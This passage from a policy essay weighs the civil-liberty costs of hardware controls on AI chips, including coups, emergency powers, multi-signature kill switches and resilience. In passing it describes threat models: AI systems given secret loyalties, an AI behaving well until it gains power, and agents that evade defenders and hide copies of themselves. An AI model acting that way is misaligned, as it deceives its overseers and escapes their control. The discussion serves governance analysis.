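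Countries that import their chips would lose some control over their own affairs. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of them offer AI chips. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. Most governments would therefore be subject to controls on equipment they neither make nor host. Gomes wants regional bodies, such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to carry out the checks and settle disputes so that poorer countries have a say in how the rules work.

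The last harm could affect everyone. Whoever runs the controls might use them to hold on to power, and could then impose all the other harms at will.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

A dispute in the summer of 2025 showed how one state may view a control held by another. The United States had just lifted its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, the Cyberspace Administration of China then summoned the company to explain whether the chips gave anyone hidden access. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the Chinese regulators were worried about "tracking and positioning". American politicians were considering requiring such tracking at the time.

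Nvidia denied that its chips contained anything of the kind, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a response in English and Chinese. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers, because anyone who learned to trigger it could disable equipment that people depend on. Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres. Reber compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

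His precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and government access undermined users' trust.

The security argument is a strong objection to any single key that can stop a large number of chips. It is weaker against the designs described earlier, because it equates a published control with a secret backdoor. Rival states could examine an open-source flexHEG, and its rules could require several governments to agree. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject these controls, because it wanted to sell chips to a customer that feared them.

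Nvidia accepted software tools that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". In November 2026, however, it decided to require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use location software. This did not create a kill switch, but customers who must accept the software to buy the chips have little choice about consenting.

China's suspicion would have been reasonable even if Nvidia's denial was true. A buyer cannot easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function, and the American government could order a company under its jurisdiction to add one later. The United States reasoned similarly when it kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its telephone networks. Gomes cites a 2024 observation by Heim that a remote off-switch could deter even American allies from using controlled chips. States that refuse these chips will look for ones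 made elsewhere, and the controls will cover fewer data centres.

### When the enforcer can rule

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

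The effect can be large even if most people obey. If an illegal order needs 20 people, each with an 80% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If software replaces 17 of them, the chance rises to 0.8³, or 51%. Real officials influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a leader can often replace someone who refuses. But replacing people takes time and creates witnesses, while changing a software setting may do neither.

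Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone at an AI developer could give a system a secret loyalty, which might pass to later systems it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

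An official could use chip controls to punish opponents quietly, though the controls alone couldn't arrest anyone or replace an army. Software would issue most chip licences, so someone able to change its instructions could refuse them to a newspaper or a rival party's data company without any subordinate having to agree. The victim might be told only that its application had failed an automatic check. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) identifies the features that current surveillance systems share: they take in huge amounts of data, draw conclusions by methods that outsiders can't inspect, and act on those conclusions with no person involved. Licensing software could easily have all of these features.

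Exclusive access is a larger danger because prevention could create it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments afraid of misuse might turn to intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a "trusted minority", an overcorrection that could entrench a totalitarian regime. The danger depends heavily on whether a halt also binds the governments that enforce it. If it does, a coup becomes harder because nobody gets AI that could replace an army. Enforcers who exempt their own laboratories remove every competitor and keep the most dangerous tool for themselves.

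Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. Davidson and colleagues describe future systems, while most of the monitoring in earlier sections needs only narrow AI and human inspectors. But institutions built to control AI would still exist when those future systems arrived, and the people in charge might have changed several times by then.

### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

A government would probably introduce the strictest controls after a frightening accident. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, calls governments' readiness to take exceptional powers in a crisis the "stomp reflex". *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), CSER's notice of an interview with him, describes the concern that strict rules from the Covid-19 pandemic could quickly become the norm.

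Some states of emergency last for years. According to Liberties, a European civil-rights organisation, Hungary's government declared one over Covid in 2020, later used the war in Ukraine to justify it, and was making it "a permanent fixture". The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. But about 99 governments declared emergencies in the first months of the pandemic, and most of those have ended.

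The risk would be higher with AI because an AI emergency has no obvious end. Floods recede and pandemics subside, but if controls on AI work, there is no disaster, just as there would be none if the danger had never been real. Officials also have little incentive to relax the rules, because they would be blamed for any later accident but face little criticism for research the rules prevented. As training methods improve, the authorities will have good reasons to ask for more power each year.

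Powers created for one purpose tend to end up serving others, a pattern known as function creep. Gomes cites a 2024 warning by Vipra that governments could use effective hardware controls to shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business by companies out of favour.

Legal limits help, but governments sometimes ignore them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their constitutions. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This might be because leaders skip votes they expect to lose, or because each added requirement is another one a government can violate.

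### Watching only the largest clusters

The simplest way to limit the loss of liberty is to watch fewer people. If dangerous training takes 100,000 chips, governments can leave home computers, university laboratories and small companies alone. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI, and suggest a limit on cluster size as a minimal rule for chips meant for small-scale use. Such a chip would not work in a large cluster but would otherwise require no reports or licences.

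This removes almost all of the burden on ordinary customers and leaves private ownership of small machines intact. It protects commercial secrecy much less, because the companies that own the largest clusters also have the most valuable secrets. It also does little to protect sovereignty, because a state will probably regard its largest clusters as vital to its security. It could even worsen the concentration of power if the owners of the few permitted clusters ended up with AI that nobody else could match.

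The protection also shrinks as training becomes more efficient and the threshold has to be lowered. Governments could announce in advance what evidence would justify a lower threshold and require a public vote each time. That would not stop them from lowering it, but people would notice that the terms had changed.

### Revealing one fact and nothing else

Another approach is to keep watching but limit what the watchers learn. A sniffer dog at an airport shows a guard whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and others generalised this idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), where structured transparency means arranging for information to be used only for one agreed purpose.

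Ordinary disclosure usually fails to do this, for two main reasons. The owner of a file can't control what someone else does with a copy, and the fact an investigator needs often comes with others that nobody needs to share. In 2010, FBI agents hunting a pair of bank robbers obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers from mobile phone masts to find one phone that had been near several of the robberies, although they needed only the numbers that appeared on more than one mast's list.

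Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. The people who process the data should not be able to see it (input privacy), and nobody should be able to work it out from the output (output privacy). Everyone needs assurance that the data is genuine (input verification) and that the computation was correct (output verification). No single party should be able to change the agreed use (flow governance).

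This could help to catch developers who divide a training run among several cloud providers. With a technique called secret sharing, officials could calculate a customer's total without a central register of individual rentals:

1. The providers choose three offices that are unlikely to conspire, for example a government agency, an industry body and a privacy regulator.
2. A provider whose customer used 8 units of compute (with one unit as 10²⁴ FLOP) picks two random numbers, say 412 and 731. It then picks a third, 865, so that the three add up to 2,008. Everyone has agreed to count only the last three digits, which give 8.
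3. It sends one number to each office. A single number reveals nothing about the 8, and neither do any two of them.
4. The other providers do the same for the same customer. Each office adds up the numbers it received.
5. The offices add their three totals together. The last three digits give the customer's total, say 33 units, which is above a threshold of 10.

A further calculation could hide even the total and reveal only that it was above 10. The offices would still need to know which accounts belonged to the same customer, so shell companies would remain a problem. A provider could also lie about the 8, and catching the lie would require verifying the inputs, which sealed meters or inspections might make possible.

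Structured transparency does most to protect trade secrets and customers' privacy, and the confidential AI inspector described earlier is an attempt to apply it to questions that need judgement. Structured transparency also protects sovereignty somewhat, because a state can prove that it kept to a limit without opening its laboratories.

A monitoring system that reveals only the answers to chosen questions gives no protection if officials choose a bad question. A system that can answer "Did this run exceed 10²⁵ FLOP?" might also be able to answer "Did this customer process documents from the opposition?" while keeping the rest of the customer's data private. Answers to harmless questions can also reveal more when combined. Ten yes-or-no answers about size are enough to place a run in one of 1,024 ranges, which could tell a rival roughly what the developer is building. The parties therefore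 have to agree on the number of questions as well as their wording, and someone has to prevent either from changing later.

### Requiring several signatures

Cryptography can enforce that kind of agreement. A chip can be designed to run an instruction only if several parties have signed it. Even a president willing to ignore a vote in parliament couldn't run the instruction without the required signatures. He could still seize the keys or threaten the people who hold them, so the keyholders should be in different countries.

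Gomes wants this protection for throttling chips, revoking licences and restricting where chips can run. He compares it to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. No single government, company or regulator would control enforcement. He also warns that the controls could entrench a vendor that owned the technology, so he wants the checking methods to be an open standard that any manufacturer can follow.

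Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a different proposal in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He would start with legal liability for harm and add hardware controls only if stronger measures proved necessary. Industrial-scale AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a trusted component that lets them run only if it receives signatures from three major international bodies each week. Withholding a signature would trigger a "soft pause", intended to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

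The same three signatures would keep every chip in the world running, so nobody could authorise one owner's chips without authorising everyone else's. An official who wanted to punish a newspaper could stop its chips only by stopping his own government's as well. An enforcer also could not exempt itself, provided that all its chips contain the component.

Because of that feature, the design cannot stop a single company that breaks a training limit or verify anything about a particular run. It is an emergency brake for the whole industry, so governments would still need inspectors or licences to deal with individual violations.

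Gomes's chips keep running until several parties agree to stop them, so a party that wants to protect a cheat can refuse to sign. Buterin's chips stop unless all three bodies agree to continue, so any one body can halt the world's AI industry or threaten to. Requiring fewer signatures to continue would make a wrongful halt less likely, but also a justified one. Suppose, for illustration, that each body has a 5% chance in a given year of withholding its signature for a bad reason and an 80% chance of withholding it in a real emergency, and that the bodies decide independently.

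| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 99% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 90% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 51% |

Requiring two signatures looks like a good compromise on these figures, but real bodies would not decide independently. If two of them depended on the same government for funding, that government could cause a wrongful stop by itself, even if the third body refused to sign.

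Signatures do more than any other design to reduce the danger of rule by the enforcer. They also help with sovereignty, but only for the states that hold keys. Chinese regulators might accept a chip that could not be stopped without China's agreement, but a smaller country would depend on three distant bodies instead of on Washington. To reassure such a country, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place its model on flexHEG devices there and give the country private access that the developer could not later revoke. The country could use the model but couldn't copy or alter it, and the arrangement wouldn't give it the ability to train its own.

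### Expiry dates and courts

An expiry date makes the government justify a power again after the panic has passed. The O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre quoted in Washington Policy Center's *It's time to reconsider state of emergency declarations for sustained crises*, recommends such dates because an extension could then need the consent of other branches of government. An expiry date is a weaker check when the holder of the power can renew it alone. The American emergency over Iran, for example, lapses by law each year unless the president, who holds the emergency powers, renews it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019 over his emergency at the Mexican border.

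Renewal by a legislature is better but can still become routine. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government wider access to business records under a power set to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed that power repeatedly until 2020. An expiry clause for chip controls would therefore work best if the government had to publish, well before the vote, what the controls had detected, how many false alarms they had caused and whom they had stopped.

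Expiry dates also conflict with the purpose of a long halt. If a halt needs renewal every five years and each vote has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that it lasts thirty years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. People who think alignment will take decades will see this as a serious flaw. As a compromise, the register of chips, which restricts hardly anyone, could be permanent, while the ban on training and any limits on research would need regular renewal.

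Courts can protect an individual company or researcher in the meantime, but judges tend to hold back in a crisis. According to Rytter's *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, they do so because the stakes are extraordinarily high, action is urgent, and the government is usually in the best position to decide what to do. All of these reasons would apply to a warning about dangerous AI, and much of the evidence would also be secret.

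For example, from 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use a law on business records to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An ordinary court ruled in 2015 that the law did not permit this, but only after people had learned from a leak in 2013 that they had grounds to sue. Gomes's other safeguards would make such a challenge easier. They would record every licence, check and enforcement action in a log that nobody could secretly alter, and would give independent groups access to the log and the right to contest decisions.

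Court review also needs to be fast, because a ruling that takes a year cannot help a company whose training run has stopped. The law could let officials pause a large run immediately, but the pause would end after a week unless a judge extended it. Wrongly pausing a run on 16,000 chips for a week would cost the company about $5.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a government could afford to repay. Paying compensation would also give officials a reason to avoid careless accusations.

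### The case for resilience instead

Some critics think governments should reject this policy even with these safeguards. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that restrict who can have powerful AI. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce when knowledge spreads and costs fall, and that they leave a few companies in control. If everyone depends on the same few models, in their view, a flaw in one can do damage everywhere.

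Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They would put defences close to where the harm happens. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the link in the message. Better filters and more secure computers would also help against human criminals, and they don't require anyone to license chips.

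Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the unbounded agent is a realistic threat. They think a system that interpreted its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They also expect people to keep the usual engineering protections, such as audits and circuit breakers, and not to hand over power merely because a system is intelligent. If they are right, prevention would impose all the losses of liberty described above to avoid something very unlikely to happen.

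Their point about concentration is a good objection to any scheme that licenses a few favoured developers, but a weaker one to a halt that binds everyone. Their answer on the unbounded agent is less convincing. They assume that bad goals show up as clumsy behaviour, but an AI may behave well only until it has power, which Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents also happened before anyone had decided to trust those agents with real targets.

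Resilience works best against harm that people can survive and learn from. An agent that never has enough will keep trying, and it may need to succeed only once. If defences stop 99% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a failed attempt may also expose the agent. Suppose that each failure gives defenders a 10% chance of finding the agent and shutting it down for good. Its chance of ever succeeding is then

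0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%,

however many times it tries.

Resilience can therefore remove most of the danger from one such agent without the controls on chips. The remaining 9% chance of permanent disaster would still be intolerable, and the next agent would bring the same risk again. The risk would be higher if the agent could hide copies of itself, because defenders would have to find them all. The case for accepting prevention's restrictions on liberty weakens as defenders get better at tracing an agent after a failed attack, but it grows stronger if agents learn to attack only when they are likely to succeed.
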